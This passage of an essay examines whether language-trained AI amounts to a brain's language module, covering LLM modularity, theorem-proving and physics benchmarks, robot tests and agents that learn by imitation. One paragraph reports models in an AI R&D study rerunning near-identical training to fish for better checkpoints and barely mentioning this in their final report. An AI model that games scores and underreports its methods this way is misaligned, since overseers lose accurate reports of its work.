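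*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a search for separate Chinese and English neurons in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English neurons hurt English more in only five. The method of measuring a neuron's importance affected which language seemed separate and how clearly. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) concerns a model with 128 "experts", blocks of neurons of which only a few handle each token. According to its subtitle, the apparent modularity of these experts "mostly dissolves" in a causal test. Specialised neurons could still exist, spread across many experts, but the result is a reason not to assume that the parts engineers label as experts are modules.

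Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that there are separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 study by Plaut and Shallice, who produced opposite deficits by damaging a network to different degrees, although it had no separate modules for the two abilities. Han and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a double dissociation alone, since they also found that tasks in different domains rely on mostly different neurons. However, seven of their nine physical tasks used the same question template, which may have increased the overlap within that domain. They did check that similar wording couldn't explain the whole pattern, and GPT-2, which could represent the words but not solve the reasoning problems, also didn't show the finer divisions.

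### Building the modules in

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of an LLM already trained on text into four modules modelled on brain networks, including ones for language, logic and social reasoning. They then trained it further so that each module specialised. Cannell had instead imagined joining separately built modules. The resulting model matched or outperformed comparable models on reasoning tests that included school mathematics, and disabling a module substantially reduced its performance.

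This suggests that a model can reason well with brain-like modules, and that the modules make it easier for engineers to see and control what the model is doing. It doesn't show that a model needs them, because ordinary LLMs did about as well on some of the tests. According to the project's web page, the theory-of-mind localiser failed to pick out units in the social module. AlKhamissi and colleagues think the localiser has too few stories, since ten of each kind are enough for a brain scan but perhaps not for an LLM. If so, some earlier failures to find theory-of-mind units may have been due more to the localiser than to the models.

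A less direct approach is to train a network so that neighbouring units respond to similar things, as they do in the cortex. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that a model trained this way, which also handles images and sound, developed separate areas for language, demanding problems and thinking about minds (theory of mind). The theory-of-mind area was only weakly selective, with average responses to the two kinds of test story 0.15 standard deviations apart. Han and colleagues also point out that the researchers didn't disable the areas to see whether the model needed them.

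### What models can't show about brains

One reason to study modules in LLMs is to learn why the brain has them. Neurons use a lot of energy, so the brain might keep its networks separate to activate only a few at a time. LLMs are under no pressure to save energy during training, so Han and colleagues infer that modules can develop without it. They suggest that separate groups of neurons prevent interference. If the same neurons handled grammar and physics, learning something new about physics could damage the model's grammar, and processing both at once could garble the signals.

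They compare this to evolution, where wings in both birds and bats suggest that wings are a good solution to flight. But LLMs learned from text people wrote, so they are less independent of the human brain than bats are of birds. If human writing about objects, minds and numbers differs in ways that reflect our separate brain networks, a model might divide its work along the same lines just by learning those patterns. LLMs show that learning can produce modules, but not that learning produced ours or that interference is the reason.

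Damaged LLMs are also doubtful models of patients with aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a computer search for damage that would make models retell Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich like people with aphasia. The target was Broca's aphasia, which disrupts grammar, Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense, or aphasia in general. The best method succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. Because the program selected damage that produced the desired symptoms, its success shows that such damage is possible, but not that strokes and damaged networks naturally have the same effects.

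*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports large differences between damaged language models and people with aphasia in how often symptoms occur, in what proportions, and which ones occur together. It concludes that human symptoms probably depend more on how the human brain happens to be organised than on the structure of language. A stroke damages the area supplied by the blocked artery, and neighbouring parts of the brain often do related work, whereas researchers can disable units scattered throughout an LLM.

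LLMs bear on the enabling claim in one way, by showing how much of human thinking can be conveyed in text. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) points out that an untrained LLM can't work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, an ability many researchers consider necessary for learning language. The model acquires this ability by learning to produce language. So an ability that comes before language in children doesn't have to come before it in every learner.

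*Language and Thought* (2025) argues that this makes it more plausible that language can transform a mind, but that it establishes only the possibility. Children probably learn to divide the world into objects, agents and causes largely without language, whereas a model trained only on text has to learn these divisions from text. The home signers in Nicaragua could mentally rotate objects and take another person's point of view without a shared language. Researchers can't create a comparable case by withholding text from such a model, because it would have nothing to learn from.

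## What systems built from language models can do

We can now check two forecasts Cannell made about LLMs. In 2022 he thought the transformers of the time were unlikely to reach AGI. In 2023 he wrote that simply enlarging GPT-3 would not lead to AGI, just as enlarging only the brain's language areas would not.

Neither forecast has clearly failed, because no system can yet do the full range of intellectual work a person can. The best systems now prove famous theorems, which is much more than one would expect of an isolated linguistic cortex, but they still struggle with physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

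### Thinking on a scratchpad

Cannell doubted transformers mainly because they lack recurrence, in which a network's output feeds back into it so it can keep working on the same thought. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes* explains that transformers gave up recurrence to suit graphics processors. In 2022 these chips could perform about 1,000 operations for every byte they fetched from memory, so they ran well only if they used each number many times. A transformer does this by processing about 1,000 steps of a sequence at once. It gains a large short-term memory, because at each step it can look back at everything earlier in the sequence. But the finished result of one step can't enter the early layers of the next until the whole batch is done.

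Cannell thought this memory mattered more than recurrence, at least at the scale of the time. He still expected AGI to need recurrence, because people's great creative achievements depend on long trains of thought in which they search through many possible designs. He thought letting a transformer write on a scratchpad and read it back would "probably help", but that the delay would keep it very limited.

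Developers now train LLMs to do roughly this. Before answering, a reasoning model writes intermediate steps, one token at a time, and reads them back as it goes. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so information could pass through at most 96 in a row while it chose a token. If a 96-layer model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, information can pass through a layer up to 96 × 10,000 = 960,000 times in a row, because each token can depend on the one before. GPT-3 could also read back its own words, but OpenAI hadn't trained it to solve problems that way.

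The scratchpad has evidently helped more than Cannell expected. But he limited his forecast to transformers in their "current form", and it's debatable whether one trained to use a scratchpad still counts. As far as outsiders know, the best models are still mostly transformers, though companies publish little about their design. If one of them reaches AGI with no recurrence except the text it writes, his main reason for doubt will have been wrong.

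### Proofs and calculations

The MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher views LLMs as only a language module. "We shouldn't expect them to be able to think," she said in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* (Musser, March 2024). "They're language processors."

Mathematics has since provided the clearest evidence that this does not describe current systems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that the agents ran on an unreleased model and that the proof checker Lean had verified the result. A month later, OpenAI released 372 more results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems,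 it is extremely hard to compute even an approximate answer slightly better than the one standard methods give. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

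A system probably could not do this just by rearranging text it had read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Another result contradicted what many experts believed. The time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows as *n* to some power, and since the 1960s mathematicians had wanted to know the lowest possible power. The method taught in school has a power of 3, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by 8. OpenAI's models proved that the lowest possible power is 9/4, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the answer was 2. A system that only repeated the most common opinion in its training text would presumably have answered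 2 as well.

Moshkovitz also found the Unique Games proof so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without help from AI. This is almost the reverse of what Mahowald and colleagues described in 2024, when LLMs wrote fluently but reasoned unreliably. When she asked, the GPT-6 model Astra could gather the claims she needed from all over the paper, so the poor writing doesn't mean the system was bad at language. The developers may have rewarded correct proofs more than readable ones.

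None of this shows that a language module is enough for mathematics. People's language areas contribute little to arithmetic or to finding hidden rules, and S.A. could still do both after losing his grammar. If LLMs resemble us in this respect, a system that proves theorems contains much more than a linguistic cortex. The proofs are evidence against calling the whole system a "linguistic cortex", but they don't show what a real linguistic cortex could do alone.

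*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents more systematically, on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. Each agent tried the whole set once with web access and once without. For one problem, an agent had to find a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions, adapt the equations to four and solve them numerically. Some weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

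| Agent | Solved with web access (out of 50) | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. With web access, Astra missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found that the experts who had supplied the problems had made the mistakes.

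Turning off web access made little difference, even for problems that depend on detailed formulas from other papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This memorisation helps explain the models' breadth, but it would not have been enough to produce the answers, because nobody had published them.

The problems required known techniques, but physicists also have to decide what is worth calculating. When a question turns out to be too hard, a good physicist finds a simpler one that is still interesting. In the researchers' experience, agents are bad at this and tend to propose problems full of dull details, though they couldn't measure this. The researchers also noted in October that AI agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. A month later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and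 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's new model had solved two open problems in black hole physics.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the conditions of theoretical physics problems and asked models what would follow. Without references, five models solved between 19% and 74% of these altered problems. The same models solved 49% to 68% of problems that required deriving published results. The best score was on the altered problems, which again suggests that the models use more than memory, but they still made conceptual errors even when they had tools.

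*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a test of 75 problems in quantum field theory, on which the strongest of 39 models scored above 95%. Sometimes a model's written reasoning didn't support its correct answer. The model may have remembered the answer, guessed it, or done some of the work without putting it into words. If it did some of the work without words, a system can learn mostly from words without doing all its thinking in them.

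### Paid work and open-ended research

Most paid work doesn't come with a precise question, as a mathematical problem usually does. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, the new best, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

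Agents can also complete much longer tasks than they used to. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimate the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour on a set of mostly software tasks. It is now as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

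Models do less well on work from inside an organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One possible reason is that a freelancer usually gets a self-contained brief, while an employee has to know what colleagues have tried and what they care about, which is often missing from any text the model can read.

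The gap is larger in open-ended research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training language models. They compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. That fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for Sol's method slowing down training. Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

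Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its final report barely mentioned them. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. So a system can understand what good research requires and still pursue a high score, perhaps because its training rewarded that.

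Owen and Bye set a demanding standard by comparing the models with a human method that had already succeeded. Most human researchers with the same task and budget would probably also fall short of it. But the newer models they tested, whose training data probably included the human paper, still didn't fully match its results, so having the idea was evidently only part of the difficulty. Lean can check a proof exactly, but a training experiment is slow and noisy, and a researcher has to judge whether a small improvement is real and whether to give up.

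### Bodies and tests designed for animals

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested LLMs on seeing, moving and handling objects, which are what animal brains mainly do. The LLMs controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. They wrote and ran code to make it do ten household and industrial tasks, each in ten new scenes.

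GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always succeeded at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

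Piano keys and abacus beads are rigid and stay where they are, so a program can work out where to put a finger. Cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it, which may explain some of the failures. Still, LLMs can handle some cloth tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a test in which the company XDOF gave GPT-6.2 Astra 16 tasks on a real two-armed robot and repeated each one 30 times. Astra tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Its average success on the 16 tasks was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before.

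General-purpose LLMs now outperform some systems designed to control robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an index in which they hold the top two places. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months, after a year with no measurable progress. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with very good results after five rounds.

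How much the LLM contributed to this success depends on what the other software does. Before these models came out, researchers on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had found that LLMs mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly. They did much better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. That combination is closer to Cannell's idea of joining separate modules than to one language module that does everything.

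Researchers have also given LLMs tests designed for animals. In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (2024), Mecattaf and colleagues used Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional laboratory that recreates animal experiments. The tests include judging distances, tracking objects that have gone out of sight and using tools. LLMs that can process images could control an agent there without special training, but children did better. The result is too old to show what current models can do, though it is one of the most direct comparisons anyone has made.

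Some newer robot tasks happen to resemble animal experiments. In one of XDOF's tasks, which Astra improved on, the robot pulls a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. Psychologists have long given similar problems to infants and apes. Unlike an ape, however, an LLM may have been trained on descriptions of those experiments. It still has to produce the right movements with a real towel, but it may not have to discover that pulling the towel moves the toy. A fairer comparison would use objects that behave in ways nobody has described, such as heavy things that float upwards in a simulated world.

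LLMs also acquired their abilities in almost the opposite order from animals. Chimpanzees can use a stick to reach food but can't do algebra, while these systems could prove theorems before they could load a washing machine. They show that a mind can do a lot of abstract reasoning without first having a skilled body. But they are a poor test of the enabling claim because they didn't start with an animal's abilities.

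### Learning after training

Another weakness Musser described in his article is that an LLM's knowledge is fixed after training. He mentioned the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", which is whether a machine could go through college, and wrote that LLMs couldn't even go through nursery school. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories.

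Engineers partly get around this by letting models keep notes. In the humanoid test, each model practised a task five times and kept only the files it had written, including notes and code. Every scored attempt was a fresh run that started with a copy of those files. Practice did not change the network, so the model carried over only what was in the files.

When a system writes notes for its later runs, language serves as part of its memory. This resembles cumulative culture more than individual learning, because each new run inherits only what an earlier run wrote down. Notes are good for facts and working code, but probably worse for skills that people learn through practice and can't explain, such as how hard to grip a wet plate.

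Developers also put new knowledge into the weights when they train the next model. That is how GPT-6 Astra gained information about the human training method, which was missing from GPT-5.6 Sol's training data. But this happens once every few months, for all users at once, and the developer decides what to include. A person starting a job learns from it every day. If an LLM could do the same by adjusting its own weights, it would come much closer to meeting Goertzel's test. The human language network is an unlikely source of this ability, though, because forming new memories of events depends heavily on the hippocampus.

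### Why these systems do not isolate language

A clean test of whether a language module is enough for human-level AI would need a system that has only language. The systems that prove theorems and control robots have also had several other kinds of training. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, calls agents such as Claude "LLMs" but explains that they are no longer just language models and now also work with other types of data.

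A language model is first trained to predict text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and training reduces the penalty −ln *p*. The penalty is 0.69 if the model assigned that token a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it assigned a 1% chance. The model therefore learns to predict whatever people wrote, including their mistakes.

Even this stage involves more than ordinary language. The text includes computer code, proofs and worked solutions, and programmers rely mainly on the multiple-demand network when they read code. Developers also add images, which give the model some information about shapes and positions that people rarely write down.

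Later, developers reward the model for completing tasks. In a simple version, the model tries a problem eight times and a program checks its answers. Suppose two attempts are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes each choice of words in the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each choice in the failed attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The scores don't depend on whether anyone has written a similar solution, so a model can learn a method that appears nowhere in its training text.

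Finally, the system has help from outside the network. It can run programs, search the web, consult its notes and work alongside copies of itself. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from 10,000 agents. A person with a computer, a library and thousands of colleagues can also do far more than they could alone, and their brain's language areas would not explain everything they achieved.

Nobody has really tested Cannell's forecast about GPT-3, because developers made the models larger but also added rewards, images and tools. This suggests that they found the additions useful, but it doesn't show that prediction alone would have failed. A much larger text predictor might have reached the same abilities at a much higher cost.

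### Did text or later training teach them to reason?

One possible explanation is that text contains enough human thought, in proofs, plans and arguments, to teach a network how to reason. On this view, rewards mostly make the model use abilities it already has. The claim that a language module trained on text is enough for human-level AI would then be nearly true, at least for reasoning, and Cannell would have underestimated what GPT-3's successors could learn from text.

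The way rewards work partly supports this view, because training can reinforce a model's successes only if text prediction has already made it good enough to succeed occasionally. If the chance of solving a problem is *p*, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. That is 57% if *p* is one in ten, but only 0.8% if *p* is one in a thousand. When all eight attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

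Yue and colleagues (2025) reported more direct evidence in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after rewarded training on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The rewarded models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but the original models solved more when given many. The rewards seemed to make the models more reliable without teaching them much that was new. But the experiments used little rewarded training by current standards, so the finding may not apply to the systems that proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

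The competing explanation is that later training developed new functions inside the same network. A model that learns to solve easy problems can then occasionally solve harder ones, and after many rounds it may be using methods that the original model would almost never have tried. The strange code in the Unique Games proof looks more like the result of such a search than something a mathematician wrote. This explanation also fits the rapid progress with robots better, because text contains little information about how far to bend an elbow. If it is right, Cannell's forecast about GPT-3 was largely correct, since reaching these abilities took more than enlarging a text predictor. His preferred picture of an AGI that grows its other modules through active learning would also look more plausible, although the models grew theirs by working through tasks that programs could check, without a childhood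 among other speakers.

Both explanations could be partly true, and we can't determine from existing results how much each contributes. Han and colleagues compared recent LLMs with GPT-2, but GPT-2 was smaller, was trained on less text and had no reward-based training, so the comparison doesn't show when in training the separate reasoning neurons appeared.

Researchers with access to saved copies of one model could repeat that analysis after each stage of training. If the model already had separate neurons for physical, social and formal reasoning by the end of text prediction, and damaging them disrupted the same abilities as in the finished model, then text prediction would explain most of the separation. If the separation appeared only after training with rewards began, that later training would explain most of it.

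In a more expensive experiment, developers could remove proofs, textbooks, code and other worked reasoning from the training text, keep billions of ordinary sentences, and then train the model with the usual rewards. The model should still learn grammar. If it also learned to reason about as well as usual, that would show that later training can build reasoning on little more than fluent language. If it became fluent but reasoned badly, other models must have learned to reason largely from reasoning that people had written down.

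## Experiments with agents that learn from others

Cannell expected a true AGI to learn language after other skills, whereas LLMs learned language first. In the comments on his 2022 essay, he described two routes to AGI. In one, developers raise an agent in a simulated world, where it learns to see, move and pursue goals before it can talk. He associated this approach with the AI company DeepMind and thought it would probably reach animal-like intelligence first. In the other, developers start with specialised modules such as GPT-3 and gradually join them together.

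Developers have gone much further along the second route, though they have mostly added abilities to one network instead of joining finished parts. But we would learn far more about the enabling claim from the first route, because if an agent had roughly the abilities of an ape and then learned a language, researchers could measure what the language changed.

### A simulated childhood

Another forum member had described getting simulated agents to learn language from scratch as an unsolved problem. Cannell thought the solution was rather obvious. He proposed reproducing a child's surroundings and training a sufficiently powerful, general model there. The agent would need a wide range of possible actions, and adults who talk to it and to each other. He guessed that this would take at least ten years of data, perhaps from a thousand volunteers who each contributed a couple of weeks. He suspected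 that nobody had bothered to try, but also that the models of 2022 might learn too slowly.

His figures are plausible. A child who is awake 12 hours a day spends about 44,000 hours awake in ten years. If 1,000 volunteers each worked two 40-hour weeks, they would supply 80,000 hours, enough for nearly two adults at a time. However, a child usually has the same few caregivers for years, who know which words the child has learned and what happened yesterday, and a new volunteer would lack this knowledge.

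In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell imagines increasingly complex simulated worlds. The simplest is a text adventure run by an LLM, a later one resembles Minecraft, and the last would be as rich as the world in *The Matrix*. Their main purpose was to test how capable agents of different designs become and how well they serve the interests of others, but an agent could also learn to talk in them. LLMs could now replace most of the volunteers. The agent itself would then learn without a huge body of text, but it would depend on teachers that had been trained on one.

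No published experiment seems to follow the whole recipe, but researchers have tried parts of it separately. Some have given a network what a child saw and heard, but no way to act. Others have built agents that act and copy each other but receive no language.

### Learning words from a child's recordings

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child sometimes wore on its head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The training data included 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The 61 hours were about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period, and roughly one seven-hundredth of the ten years in Cannell's recipe.

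One part of the network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and utterance occurred together, and less similar when they didn't. An utterance whose similarity to the frame is *s* gets a weight of exp(*s*/τ), where τ is a small constant. Training reduces −ln *p*, the same penalty that text prediction uses, where *p* is the share of the total weight held by the utterance that occurred with the frame. If two utterances have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, and τ is 0.07, the first gets about 17 times the weight of the second, so *p* is about 95% if the first is the one that occurred with the frame.

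To test the network, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four images from the child's video. It chose the right image 61.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. It scored only 34.7% with 64 kinds of object photographed on a white background. Some of its mistakes were understandable. For example, it connected "hand" with sand because the adults mainly said the word while the child was playing with sand.

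Vong and colleagues studied how much a learner needs besides the ability to notice which sights and words go together. Their results suggest that a learner with this ability can learn many everyday nouns with no built-in knowledge of language. Teaching would still help, since they estimate that one deliberately labelled image is as useful as at least seven examples from ordinary speech.

Two members of the team, Vong and Lake, repeated the experiment in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (2025), using about 500 hours of video from three children. They trained separate networks for each child and tested them on 41 kinds of object, place and body part. The best networks for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The third child's parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see, which may explain the lowest score. Giving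 the networks a more powerful language component, or also training them to predict the next word, made little difference, so what the adults talked about may have mattered more than the design of the learner.

These networks could go through the same recordings hundreds of times, which gave them a great advantage over a child. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued that this undermines any conclusion about how children learn. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore played one child's video to a network only once, in chronological order. Their method divides the video into events of about three minutes and teaches the network to recognise which frames belong to the same event. It also stores some earlier material and mixes it with new material during training. The table compares results on the same four-image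 test.

| Training | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues' network | 61.6% |
| The same network, with the utterances randomly paired with other frames | 26.7% |
| CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues' rerun of the original method, with 400 passes through the data | 57.3% |
| One pass in order, with no stored examples | 27.5% |
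| One pass in order, with stored examples but no division into events | 36.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues' full method | 43.4% |

A network can evidently learn some words from a single pass through video, but only if it can revisit part of what it has seen. The full method stored up to 60% of the video. Reducing this to 12% lowered accuracy to about 38%. People also seem to replay some experiences, especially during sleep, but presumably less than half of what they have seen.

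The child in the video also helped the network learn by choosing what to look at and pick up, and adults often talked about whatever had caught the child's attention. The network made no such choices itself. It also learned only names for things, which Kanzi and Nim could learn too.

### Learning grammar from less text

Entrants in the BabyLM contests train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, a more realistic amount of text for learning language. Vong and colleagues cite an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so a child might hear 10 million words in one and a half to five years.

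After the first contest, in 2023, the organisers reported that the winning models had outscored some models trained on vastly more text. Many entrants gave their models easier material first, as a parent might, but this seldom helped much. In the second contest, none of the entries that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. A model therefore seems able to learn a good deal of grammar from a child's quantity of words, without seeing or doing anything. However, the larger training set has more words than most young children hear, and entrants may train on it many times. The third contest, in 2025, added a track in which a model could interact with a teacher, which is a little closer to Cannell's recipe.

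In *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain*, Daniel Mitropolsky and Christos Papadimitriou (2025) simulated neurons that start with random connections. A connection gets stronger when one neuron helps to set off another, and neurons in the same area compete, so only a few are active at once. The model received short sentences together with signals representing what each one described. It learned what the words meant, which were nouns and which were verbs, and the language's usual word order. It could then produce sentences it had never received.

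This makes Cannell's idea of a learned linguistic cortex more credible, because real neurons could follow the model's learning rules. But the researchers decided which brain areas the model would have, and its sentences are far simpler than a three-year-old's. The model also has no reason to talk. It receives each sentence together with its meaning, whereas a child has to work out what the speaker is talking about.

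### Agents that copy an expert

Working out what another person is doing is easier to study without words. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes agents that move around a simulated landscape with hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. An agent gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses one for each mistake. The order changes each episode, and nobody tells the agent what it is. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order is right one time in 12.

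During training, an expert that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent and sometimes disappeared partway through. The expert was a simple program. The researchers measured how much an agent learned from it with this formula:

CT = ½ × (*A*<sub>full</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>)/*E* + ½ × (*A*<sub>half</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>)/*E*

*E* is the expert's score. The other terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, never appears, or leaves halfway. Suppose an agent scores zero alone. If it can only follow, it matches the expert's score when the expert stays and gets half that score when the expert leaves halfway, so CT is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. If it also remembers the route perfectly, CT is 1.

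In a simple landscape with four spheres, agents first wandered about, then learned to follow the expert, and then learned to remember the route after the expert had gone. Finally, they learned to find the correct order of the spheres by trial and error, without an expert. They scored higher than the expert, which always went through the centre of a sphere although touching the edge was enough. Agents that had trained alone learned to stay away from the spheres, so the agents needed an expert to develop a skill they could later use alone. Language seems to play a similar role in learning to understand false beliefs.

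The best agents also learned to copy in complicated landscapes they had never seen, and could repeat a route several times after the expert left. To check that the agents were copying, the researchers had the expert go round the spheres in one direction or the other, with the same reward for each. In all 1,000 trials, the agent completed the circuit in the direction the expert had taken.

Bhoopchand and colleagues found that this ability required a memory, an expert that came and went, and tasks that gradually got harder. The agent also needed extra training in predicting where the expert was, because its general learning method alone left it treating the expert as part of the background. Since the agent needed this extra task to pay attention to the expert, Byrnes's view that small inborn interests determine what a brain learns looks more plausible. However, tracking someone's position is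 much simpler than the joint attention that infants seek.

But the agents copied too readily. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, they followed it and kept repeating it after the expert had left, presumably because they had almost never encountered a bad expert. They could also copy a human, but the tests included only one, a member of the research team. The researchers also couldn't tell whether an agent remembered the order of the spheres or just the path it had taken. Moving the spheres when the expert leaves could test this.

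### Skills that build up over generations

An agent that only copies can never add to what its group knows. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to combine copying with discovery in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. Their agents had to memorise a sequence of digits, find coloured goals in the right order, or plan a short route between cities without seeing where all the cities were. Each new agent learned alongside the best one from the previous generation. It saw that agent all the time at first, then less and less often, and had to finish alone. It earned rewards only for doing the task well, not for copying.

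The researchers tested two kinds of inheritance. In one, all generations shared a network that had already learned how to learn from others, and only the contents of its short-term memory changed. In the other, every generation trained a new network from scratch. The first is roughly like passing on facts, and the second like passing on skills that take years to learn. In both cases, a series of generations did better than a single agent with the same total experience. On the digit task with new networks, the second generation already beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations.

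Part of this advantage may come from starting with a new network, because a network that trains for a long time tends to get stuck in the habits it learned early. Cook and colleagues tested this by resetting the last two layers of a lone agent's network, which did help. Agents that had their layers reset and also learned from a previous generation did better still, so copying helped beyond the effect of the reset.

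Before the experiments with a shared network, the agents practised with a demonstrator that knew the answer but made deliberate mistakes. If it made too few, the agents came to rely on it and built up less knowledge later, but if it made too many, they never learned to copy. The simple model in which a culture's knowledge levels off at 1/(1−*f*) leaves out this effect of reliance, because each generation in it discovers one new unit however accurately it copies. If each generation instead discovers *a* units, the limit is *a*/(1−*f*). Suppose that raising the fidelity *f* from 90% to 99% halves the number of discoveries. The limit still rises from 10 units to 50, so more accurate copying can increase a culture's knowledge even when it considerably reduces discovery.

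None of these agents could talk, so skills can build up over generations without language, at least when an observer can see everything worth knowing. Here, an agent's route through the goals shows the entire solution. Much human knowledge can't be fully learned by watching. Someone who watches a cook soak a poisonous root for three days can't see what would happen after only one. Language may be especially useful for passing on reasons, warnings and events that nobody present has seen.

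Researchers could test this with similar agents by letting one population exchange messages while another learns only by watching, then comparing them on tasks where actions reveal the solution and tasks where they don't. If the messages helped only when actions didn't reveal the solution, that would support a fairly precise version of the enabling claim. The agents would have to invent a use for the messages, since giving them a finished language would skip an important part of the problem.

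### What conversation could add

Beuls and Van Eecke (2024) argue in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* that a learner needs to take part in conversations to acquire language as people do. A child who hears "bear gone" as a toy bear disappears can guess what the whole phrase means. If the child later hears "ball gone" as a ball rolls out of sight, they can work out what each word contributes. These guesses can be wrong, as when a Flemish toddler who heard parents say "goed weekend" on leaving the day-care centre began to say it whenever leaving the room to get a toy. Further conversations correct such mistakes, because people react when a child uses a phrase oddly.

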